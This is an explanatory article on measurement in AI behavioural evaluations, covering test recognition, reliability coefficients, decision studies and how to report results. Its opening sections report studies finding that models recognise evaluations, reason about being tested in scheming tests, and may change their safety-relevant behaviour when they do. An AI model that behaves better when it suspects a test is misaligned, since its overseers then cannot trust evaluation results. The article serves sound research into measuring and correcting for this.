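Test recognition is a particular problem for behavioural evaluations because recognising a dilemma as a test of honesty may change a model's response, whereas recognising a physics question as a test doesn't help solve it. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter uses this difference to separate propensities from capabilities.

The bias depends on how often a model recognises a test (q) and how much its rate of misbehaviour falls when it does (d). If its rate is r when it does not recognise a test, the evaluation measures r − q × d. Recognising a test can also raise the rate, because a model may misbehave more if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

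There is more evidence about q than about d. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a set of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. If newer models also recognise tests more often without being asked, propensity scores could improve from one generation to the next even if behaviour in real use stayed the same.

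Recognising a test when asked is different from recognising it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Apollo Research report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned evaluations rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't reason before answering mentioned evaluations in under 1% of cases, but they may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, and in every model the classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The classifiers may partly pick up differences in style, but their results suggest that the rate at which models mention being tested underestimates q.

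The evidence on d conflicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal activations linked to test recognition changed safety-relevant behaviour.

Both results could be correct. Suppose a model recognises the test in every run where it says so and in 80% of the runs where it doesn't. Comparing the two groups of runs would then show only a fifth of d. Changing the model's activations avoids this problem, but it may affect more than test recognition.

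The uncertainty has already led an outside evaluator to decline to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. The model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Turning test recognition into a context effect

A bias that affects every prompt equally is hard to detect from the pattern of responses. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for runs in which a model passed hard items but failed easy ones. This check flagged 97% of runs when the instruction took effect only on items with a trigger phrase. It flagged 35% when the instruction applied to every item, because a uniformly cautious run looks like one from a safer model.

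Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the uniform cases. However, this comparison works only if test recognition did not affect the earlier results. A model that recognises every test would show no change. The models in this experiment also followed an explicit instruction, so the detection rates may be lower for a model that has learned to hide its behaviour.

A more direct approach is to vary how realistic the prompts are. The evaluator writes each context as a bare question and as the same question inside a realistic conversation or task, then compares the two, because neither version alone would reveal the bias. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the bare versions as tests and gives in to 24% of them, and it recognises 20% of the realistic versions and gives in to 36%. The rate rises by 12 points as recognition falls by 60 points, so d is 0.12 ÷ 0.60, or 20 points.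 If the model recognised none of the prompts as tests, the rate would be 36 + 0.20 × 20 = 40%.

The estimate is imprecise with few prompts. With the components of the invented example and 100 contexts in both versions, the standard error of d is about 10 points, even if the evaluator knows the recognition rates exactly. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 400 contexts. Comparing several models requires a separate estimate for each, because differences in q × d between models distort the ranking.

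The calculation also assumes that realism affects behaviour only through recognition. A realistic conversation is longer and may put more pressure on the model, which could raise the rate even if recognition didn't change. The evaluator should add realism in several ways and check whether the rate rises most where recognition falls most.

A test-like prompt can also influence a model that does not recognise it as a test. One benchmark question in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's post asks whether to book an elephant trek or visit a sanctuary in Thailand. The post argues that people who compare the two online are almost always animal advocates, so a model may give an advocate's answer because it is continuing a familiar pattern. The evidence is thin, mainly a web search and one model's reasoning on this question. But the argument gives another reason to place the same choice in an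 ordinary travel-planning conversation, whether or not the model mentions a test.

Human ratings of realism don't show whether a model recognises a test, because it may do so from features that people overlook. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had people rate 100 of their scenarios for realism, and the average was 4.1 out of 5. An evaluator can measure recognition by asking the model to tell its own test transcripts from transcripts of real use, and by grading its reasoning for signs of suspicion. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides a grading guide that separates hedged remarks ("this might be a test") from confident ones. The real transcripts should come from the same model family, because Li and colleagues found that models rated transcripts by Claude models as less test-like than those by GPT or Gemini models.

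### Scores that mix several behaviours

Suppose an evaluator tests honesty, sycophancy and persuasion with 100 prompts each and reports the average as "misalignment". Suppose also that each behaviour has the same variance components as the invented example, and that the three behaviours are unrelated, so that a model's honesty, for example, does not help predict its sycophancy.

The average of the three true rates then has a variance of 0.010 ÷ 3 = 0.0033, and the error variance is 0.190 ÷ 300 = 0.0006. Reliability is about 0.84, the same as for each behaviour alone. As Ellis and Sijtsma's proof implies, a score that mixes unrelated things can be reliable. But two models with the same score may have opposite problems, so a developer can't tell from the score which problem to fix.

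Cronbach's alpha doesn't reveal this, because it depends only on the average covariance between prompts. Here, only prompts about the same behaviour covary, but the average across all pairs is high enough to give an alpha of 0.83.

McDonald's omega, named after the psychometrician Roderick McDonald, starts from a factor model, which explains the correlations between prompts by a few underlying variables. A general factor influences every prompt, and a group factor influences only the prompts about one behaviour. Omega comes in two versions:

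omega total = variance due to general and group factors ÷ total variance of the score

omega hierarchical = variance due to the general factor ÷ total variance of the score

Omega total measures reliability. It equals alpha if a single factor influences all prompts equally. Otherwise, alpha is somewhat lower, as long as the errors are independent. Omega hierarchical shows how far the score measures something that all the behaviours have in common. The table compares three cases that differ only in how strongly the models' true rates on the three behaviours correlate.

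| Correlation between behaviours | Alpha | Omega total | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Alpha changes by only 0.11 between the first case and the last, while omega hierarchical goes from 0 to 0.94.

### Do misbehaviours go together?

Studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether alignment has a general factor. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, from honesty to scheming, in 904 scenarios. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. One component explained 60% of the variance and the next explained 8%. Petrova and Burden concluded that alignment behaves as a unified construct, like general intelligence in people.

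Their alpha of 0.978 adds little to this argument, because 37 behaviours that correlated at only 0.20 would still have an alpha of 0.90. The correlations are better evidence, but they have other possible explanations. The models' general scores correlated at 0.72 with a capability index, so the factor may partly measure how advanced a model is. Developers may also train against many kinds of misbehaviour at once, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge.

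A shared bias can produce a general factor too. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored all the behaviours. In the invented example, if the judge's leniency varied between models with a variance of 0.005, unrelated behaviours would correlate at 0.005 ÷ 0.015, or 0.33, even without any noise. Test recognition could have the same effect. Petrova and Burden report negligible favouritism towards Claude models, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings. But those ratings covered 50 scenarios, about two for each of the 24 models, which is too few to measure the judge's leniency towards each one.

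Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and 134 models and reached a different conclusion. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, whereas three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (r = 0.01). Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful, so scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on a benchmark of harmless ones. These opposing scores would partly cancel out in an average, and if harmful requests had more weight, a model could raise the average by refusing more of everything.

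The choice of behaviours explains part of the disagreement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark on which excessive caution lowers the score, while most of the behaviours Petrova and Burden studied have no such direct trade-off. The judges also differed between the eight benchmarks, so one judge's leniency could not make all the scores correlate. A single behaviour may be more uniform. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant factor in how models refuse different kinds of harmful request. The evidence so far therefore supports averaging over kinds of harmful request more than averaging over honesty, sycophancy and persuasion.

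An average can hide an exception even when behaviours usually improve together. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* scored emotional support from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, but the average of the nine fell by only 0.32. That dimension accounted for about 85% of the total decline.

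The simplest way to check for a mixed score is to split the prompts by behaviour and correlate the resulting scores across models. In the example with unrelated behaviours, two random halves of the 300 prompts would correlate at 0.72, while the honesty and sycophancy scores would correlate at about 0. The evaluator should apply Spearman's correction for measurement error to the correlation between behaviours, so that noise doesn't make related behaviours look unrelated. It also helps to use different judges for different behaviours and to check whether the correlation persists among models of similar capability.

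This check needs many models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which covers both nearly unrelated behaviours and closely related ones. Estimating omega hierarchical requires at least three behaviours and is no more precise. With so few models, the evaluator can't establish that the average has a single meaning and should report each behaviour separately.

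## Choosing and reporting the numbers of contexts, wordings and samples

Anyone planning a behavioural evaluation must choose how many contexts to test, how many wordings to write for each context, and how many samples to draw from each wording. A small pilot provides estimates of the variance components. A decision study then uses these in the general formula to project the error of each possible design, without new data.

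### Dividing 1,000 responses

Suppose the pilot gives the same variance components as the invented example, and the evaluator can collect 1,000 responses from each of 20 models. The standard errors in the table are for comparisons between models given the same prompts.

| Contexts | Wordings per context | Samples per wording | Reliability | Standard error (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
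| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.82 | 4.8 | $700 |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.4 | $2,400 |
| 250 | 2 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.6 | $5,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.4 | $21,400 |

With ten contexts, almost 90% of the error variance comes from the model-by-context component, which extra wordings and samples can't reduce.

Using 1,000 contexts, each with one wording and one sample, gives the highest reliability. However, the evaluator can't separate the variance due to contexts, wordings and samples, and so can't tell whether a smaller design would have been nearly as reliable. Using 250 contexts, with two wordings per context and two samples per wording, lowers reliability by less than 0.01 and lets the evaluator estimate all the variance components.

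### When good contexts are expensive

The costs in the table are also invented. They are based on $20 for a person to write and check a context, $1 for a wording and $0.02 for a response, so one sample from each of the 20 models costs $0.40. Contexts are expensive because each has to be realistic, differ from the others and put the intended pressure on the model. Language models can write them cheaply, but the scenarios that GPT-5.5 generated for Blandfort and Pawar rarely reproduced the pressure of the originals.

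For a given budget, the error is smallest when the numbers of contexts, wordings and responses are each proportional to the square root of their variance component divided by their unit cost. This gives:

wordings per context = √((cost of a context ÷ cost of a wording) × (s_mw ÷ s_mc))

samples per wording = √((cost of a wording ÷ cost of a sample) × (s_e ÷ s_mw))

In the example, these are √(20 × 0.5) = 3.2 and √(2.5 × 16) = 6.3, so the evaluator should use about three wordings per context and six samples per wording. The same $700 then pays for 23 contexts instead of ten, and reliability rises from 0.82 to 0.88 even though each model gives 414 responses instead of 1,000.

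With this design, a reliability of 0.90 takes 29 contexts and costs about $880. Using a new context for every response would take 171 contexts and cost about $3,660. The exact numbers of wordings and samples matter little, since five wordings with four samples each would reach 0.90 for about $890. If a context costs no more than a wording, the first formula gives a number below one, so the evaluator should write a new context instead of a paraphrase.

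These designs estimate the average efficiently but give imprecise rates for individual contexts. With three wordings and six samples of each, one model's rate in one context has a standard error of about 12 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 12 wordings with 13 samples each, or 156 responses per context instead of 18. An evaluator who wants to know in which contexts a model misbehaves should therefore plan for the extra responses from the start. One looking for rare behaviours may need many more contexts than the formula recommends.

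### How far to trust a small pilot

A pilot with 20 models, 20 contexts, two wordings per context and two samples per wording requires 80 responses per model. It costs about $470 at the same prices, but the evaluator can reuse the pilot's contexts and responses in the main evaluation.

If the errors are roughly normal, the pilot's estimate of 0.020 for the model-by-context component has a standard error of about 0.006. Its estimate of 0.010 for the model-by-wording component has a standard error of about 0.008, so the pilot could easily miss it. The 95% interval for the model component runs from about 0.004 to 0.025, because 20 models are too few to estimate precisely how much models differ in general. The projected number of contexts needed for a reliability of 0.90 could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 66.

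Aiming for a target standard error instead of a target reliability avoids most of this uncertainty, because the calculation doesn't use the model component, which the pilot estimates badly. For a 10-point difference between two models to be just statistically significant, the evaluation needs 25 contexts with three wordings and six samples. The uncertainty in the pilot gives a range of about 17 to 32 contexts.

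The pilot also has to include judges if the evaluation depends on them. Suppose one judge's leniency towards particular models has a variance of 0.002. With 29 contexts, reliability is 0.76 with one judge and 0.85 with three. With one judge, reliability cannot exceed 0.010 ÷ 0.012, or 0.83, however many contexts are used.

### Decision studies on real benchmarks

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies the two steps to AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether responses are safe in 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes AILuminate, funded the work. Four models answered 36 prompts, which gave 141 responses after three refusals were removed. Three judge models scored these responses using several versions of the judging instructions. The table shows the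 main sources of variance in the overall safety rate.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | under 0.5% |

The three terms involving judges add up to 73%, and the total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. The judges disagreed mainly about a small group of borderline responses, since 94% of the ratings were "safe".

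The decision study starts from a design with one judge and one version of the instructions. Using three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more versions and repeating every judgment eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original design, yet cut the standard error by only another 5%. An evaluator could cut the standard error by 9% without spending more by scoring fewer responses with more judges.

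The 0.5% share for wording reflects changes to the judge's instructions only, because the responses were the same throughout. It therefore doesn't show that rewording the prompts has little effect on how safely models behave. It also understates the effect on judges, because different instructions moved different judges in different directions. This variation is the 12.4% in the table.

The shares also describe error in the overall safety rate, not in comparisons between models. A judge who is equally strict with every model contributes to the 43.8% but doesn't change the ranking. Messing acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the interaction between judges and the models they score, which matters most for a ranking.

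Messing's second example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all the terms for wording together for 2.7%. The analysis compared three ways to spend the same number of responses:

- Asking each question three times in one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the decision study's design at every budget.
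- Asking each question once in one wording worked well until the 200 available questions ran out, after which a larger budget didn't help.
- The decision study's design also began with more questions, but then added wordings, and at large budgets its error was about half that of the single-wording design.

The last result depends on the small pool of questions. An evaluator who can write new questions would usually do better to keep adding them.

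The 2.7% also depends on what counts as a wording. Messing tried a fifth version of the prompt that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before giving an answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording from 2.7% to 70%. Messing reasonably excluded this version because it changed the answer format, but a reader who saw only one of the two figures would misjudge how much such choices matter.

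Messing tested whether judge models could replace the human voters on Chatbot Arena, who choose the better of two responses. With one judge and one version of the instructions, the usual 95% intervals worked reasonably well for 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average over all judges and instructions only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around a value specific to that judge and wording.

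Small pilots seem good enough to decide what to add next. In Messing's simulations, the decision study always identified the most useful change when its assumptions held, and violating them biased the results by at most 9%. On real data, a small sample led to the same broad advice as a run eight times as large. But a pilot can't measure variation it doesn't include. The noise between repeated judgments ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes, so a pilot on one hazard category could be wrong about another by a factor of 30. Messing recommends starting with a broad set of plausible judges and using the results as a diagnostic rather than as a mechanical rule.

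### Estimating the effect of many wordings

A decision study projects the error of an average, but an evaluator may want to know how a model behaves under the worst wordings. Suppose a model gives in 34% of the time on average in one context, and its rate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the rates are roughly normal, about one wording in twenty produces a rate above 54%. These high rates will matter more than the average to an attacker who can try different wordings.

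Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval to estimate the whole distribution of a model's scores over a given set of prompt templates. The evaluator tests a small share of the combinations of template and question, balanced so that each template and each question appears about equally often. A statistical model then predicts the rest:

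P(correct) = σ(θ − β)

Here θ is how much a template helps, β is the difficulty of the question, and σ is the logistic function. Averaging each template's observed and predicted results gives its score, and sorting the scores gives the median, the worst 5% and so on.

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates from about as many responses as two runs of the benchmark with a single template. Using template features, such as the presence of line breaks, to share information between templates improved the estimates in most cases. The extremes of the distribution, which matter most for finding the worst wordings, were usually harder to estimate than the median.

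The basic formula assumes that a template shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount on every question. For example, a template that raises the success rate on one question from 50% to 62% should raise the rate on another from 10% to about 15%. In a sycophancy test, an aggressive objection would have to raise the log-odds of the model giving in by the same amount whether the subject is a drug dose or a poem. The method also requires templates that fit every context, so it can't be used directly when each context has its own wordings.

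Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, address the number of wordings instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator chooses an acceptable error and how often the result may exceed it. Lior and colleagues suggest 0.01, or one point, and 10%.
2. The evaluator defines a set of changes to the prompt that preserve its meaning, such as paraphrases and different answer labels.
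3. A cheap reference model runs on a large number of resampled prompts, 100 in their study. The evaluator looks for the smallest number whose mean and variance reliably stay within the chosen error of the values for all 100.
4. All the models then run on a random sample of prompts of that size, and the evaluator reports the distribution of scores, for example as a box plot.

This assumes that every variation is equally likely and that the other models need no more resampling than the reference model. Lior and colleagues found that the number of resamplings needed for Llama-3.1-8B was a safe upper limit for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, but also that this number differs between models and datasets. A reference model from another family may therefore be a poor guide.

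Treating the 100 resamplings as the truth can also make too few prompts look sufficient. As a subset approaches 100 prompts, its average has to approach the average of the 100, even if that average is inaccurate. In the invented context where rates vary by 12 points between wordings, keeping the average within one point of the true value 95% of the time takes about 580 wordings, but comparing subsets with the average of 100 would suggest about 86. The evaluator should therefore distrust any estimate of the number of prompts needed that is close to the size of the reference run.

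*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) used ReliableEval's approach to reword 222 questions about literature and language up to ten times each, which produced over 36,000 responses, a realistic scale for a benchmark with fixed questions. But neither ReliableEval nor PromptEval resamples the questions, so a small error over wordings does not measure how much the score would change with new contexts. In the invented example, ten contexts leave a standard error of about 6 points in a model's rate even with unlimited wordings and samples.

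### Hierarchical models

Hierarchical models jointly estimate the average, the variance components and the rate in each context. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The package is intended partly for expensive evaluations with fewer than 20 results each.

The main idea is partial pooling, in which the estimate for one context also uses the results from the others. With known variance components, the estimate is a weighted average of the context's own rate and the overall rate. The weight on the context's own rate is:

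weight = variance between contexts ÷ (variance between contexts + error variance of the context's rate)

In the earlier example with five kinds of user, the variance between contexts was 0.009, the overall rate was 30% and the rate for physicians was 43%. With 12 wordings, the error variance is 0.001, the weight on the physicians' own rate is 0.90 and the estimate for physicians is about 42%. With only one wording, the error variance is 0.012, the weight falls to 0.43 and the estimate is about 36%. The estimate for a context with little data is pulled further towards the average, so a few unlucky responses distort it less.

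Partial pooling can also hide the contexts that matter most. It usually assumes that contexts' effects follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale. A language model that behaves well everywhere except on drug doses violates that assumption, and with few responses, partial pooling would make its behaviour on drug doses look better than it is.

HiBayES is Bayesian, so it also requires a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is subjective, but argue that others can at least criticise an assumption that is written down. The prior matters most when there are few groups. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. A plain average over questions is about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical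 estimate measures something different. It gives the domains equal weight, so it lies midway between their scores. Two domains provide hardly any information about how much domains vary, so the uncertainty in that estimate depends heavily on the prior.

Their rule of treating two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's is unsafe. Suppose one model's rate has an interval of 28% to 32% and another's has an interval of 10% to 60%. These models would count as equivalent, but the second could misbehave twice as often as the first. To show that two models are equivalent, an evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between their rates and check that it excludes any difference large enough to matter.

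Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose related models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also known as NIST AI 800-3. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger set of similar questions. This is the same as the distinction between fixed and randomly drawn contexts. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, but required more assumptions.

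NIST also gives an example of how the components help with planning. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, the models answered repeated questions more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. Extra repeats would therefore help less on the tables than on the fallacies, and extra questions would help more, which the average scores don't show.

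Conventional confidence intervals are a reasonable alternative to hierarchical models for small evaluations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a package that uses them, although the paper acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages with small samples. For a single average over a few dozen contexts, the clustered standard error is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

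Almost all the tests of these methods used capability benchmarks. Lior and colleagues used MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and the factual test SimpleQA. HiBayES used coding, reading and reasoning questions and GAIA, a test of AI agents. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. PromptEval also mainly used capability benchmarks, but an additional test varied the instructions given to judges, and the ranking of four models changed under 36% of those instructions. The same mathematics applies to yes/no judgments of behaviour, but the methods may not reduce the number of evaluations needed by as much, because behavioural responses can vary more between samples and a model's behaviour in one context may not predict its behaviour in another well.

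### What an evaluation report should contain

The table shows how an evaluator might report the invented evaluation with 29 contexts, three wordings per context and six samples per wording.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Universe of prompts | English conversations in which a user disputes a correct factual answer without evidence. The specification for the contexts is public. |
| Weights | All 29 contexts count equally. |
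| Variance components | Model 0.010, model-by-context 0.020, model-by-wording 0.010, sampling 0.160, context 0.020, wording 0.005 |
| Score with clustered interval | Model A gives in 34% of the time (95% interval 25% to 43%). |
| Scores by context | A separate file gives each model's 29 rates, with 18 responses behind each. |
| Reliability and set of models | 0.90 for all 20 models, which the report names, and 0.69 for the five newest, whose true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points |

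The correct interval depends on which prompts the score is meant to cover. If it covers only these prompts, the evaluator can calculate the interval from the differences between samples, which gives 31% to 37% instead of 25% to 43%. Many published intervals are of this narrower kind. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for command-line agents, whose published intervals count only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. These intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. After allowing for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs. The wider intervals show how much of the apparent precision came from holding the tasks and software fixed, though overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal.

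Reporting scores by context can show when a reliable average combines contexts that rank models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared nine ways of measuring how persuasive 15 models are. One method had a reliability of 0.82, even though the models ranked quite differently under its two personas (correlation −0.30). This is possible because the reliability calculation treats the two personas as fixed. The correlation gives no evidence that the score is reliable across personas in general, although with 15 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.25. In another method, the rankings under each of 11 strategies were similar to the pooled ranking (correlations of 0.64 to 0.95), so reporting only the average would have lost much less information.

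Each of Model A's 29 rates is based on 18 responses and has a standard error of about 12 points, so some will be far too high by chance. Readers therefore shouldn't treat the highest rate as a discovery. The file should include the number of responses and an interval for every rate, and the evaluator should retest any alarming context with new wordings.

The report also has to describe the judges and the settings, because either can change the ranking. In the persuasion study, one method that pits models against each other in debates had a reliability of 0.74 when messages were limited to 512 tokens, the units of text that models produce. Without the limit, reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one. A reader who didn't know about the limit could mistake its effects for differences in persuasiveness.

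Finally, the evaluator should state how many versions of the evaluation they tried. Suppose a developer runs 27 versions of the invented evaluation, each with new contexts, and publishes the one in which Model A looks best. On average, this lowers the published rate by about two standard errors, from 34% to about 25%, without any change to the model. The number 27 comes from Meta, which tested that many private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the top scorer. Messing estimates that with one judge and one wording in place of human voters, this kind of selection would gain a developer 56 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce the estimated gain to 32 points.
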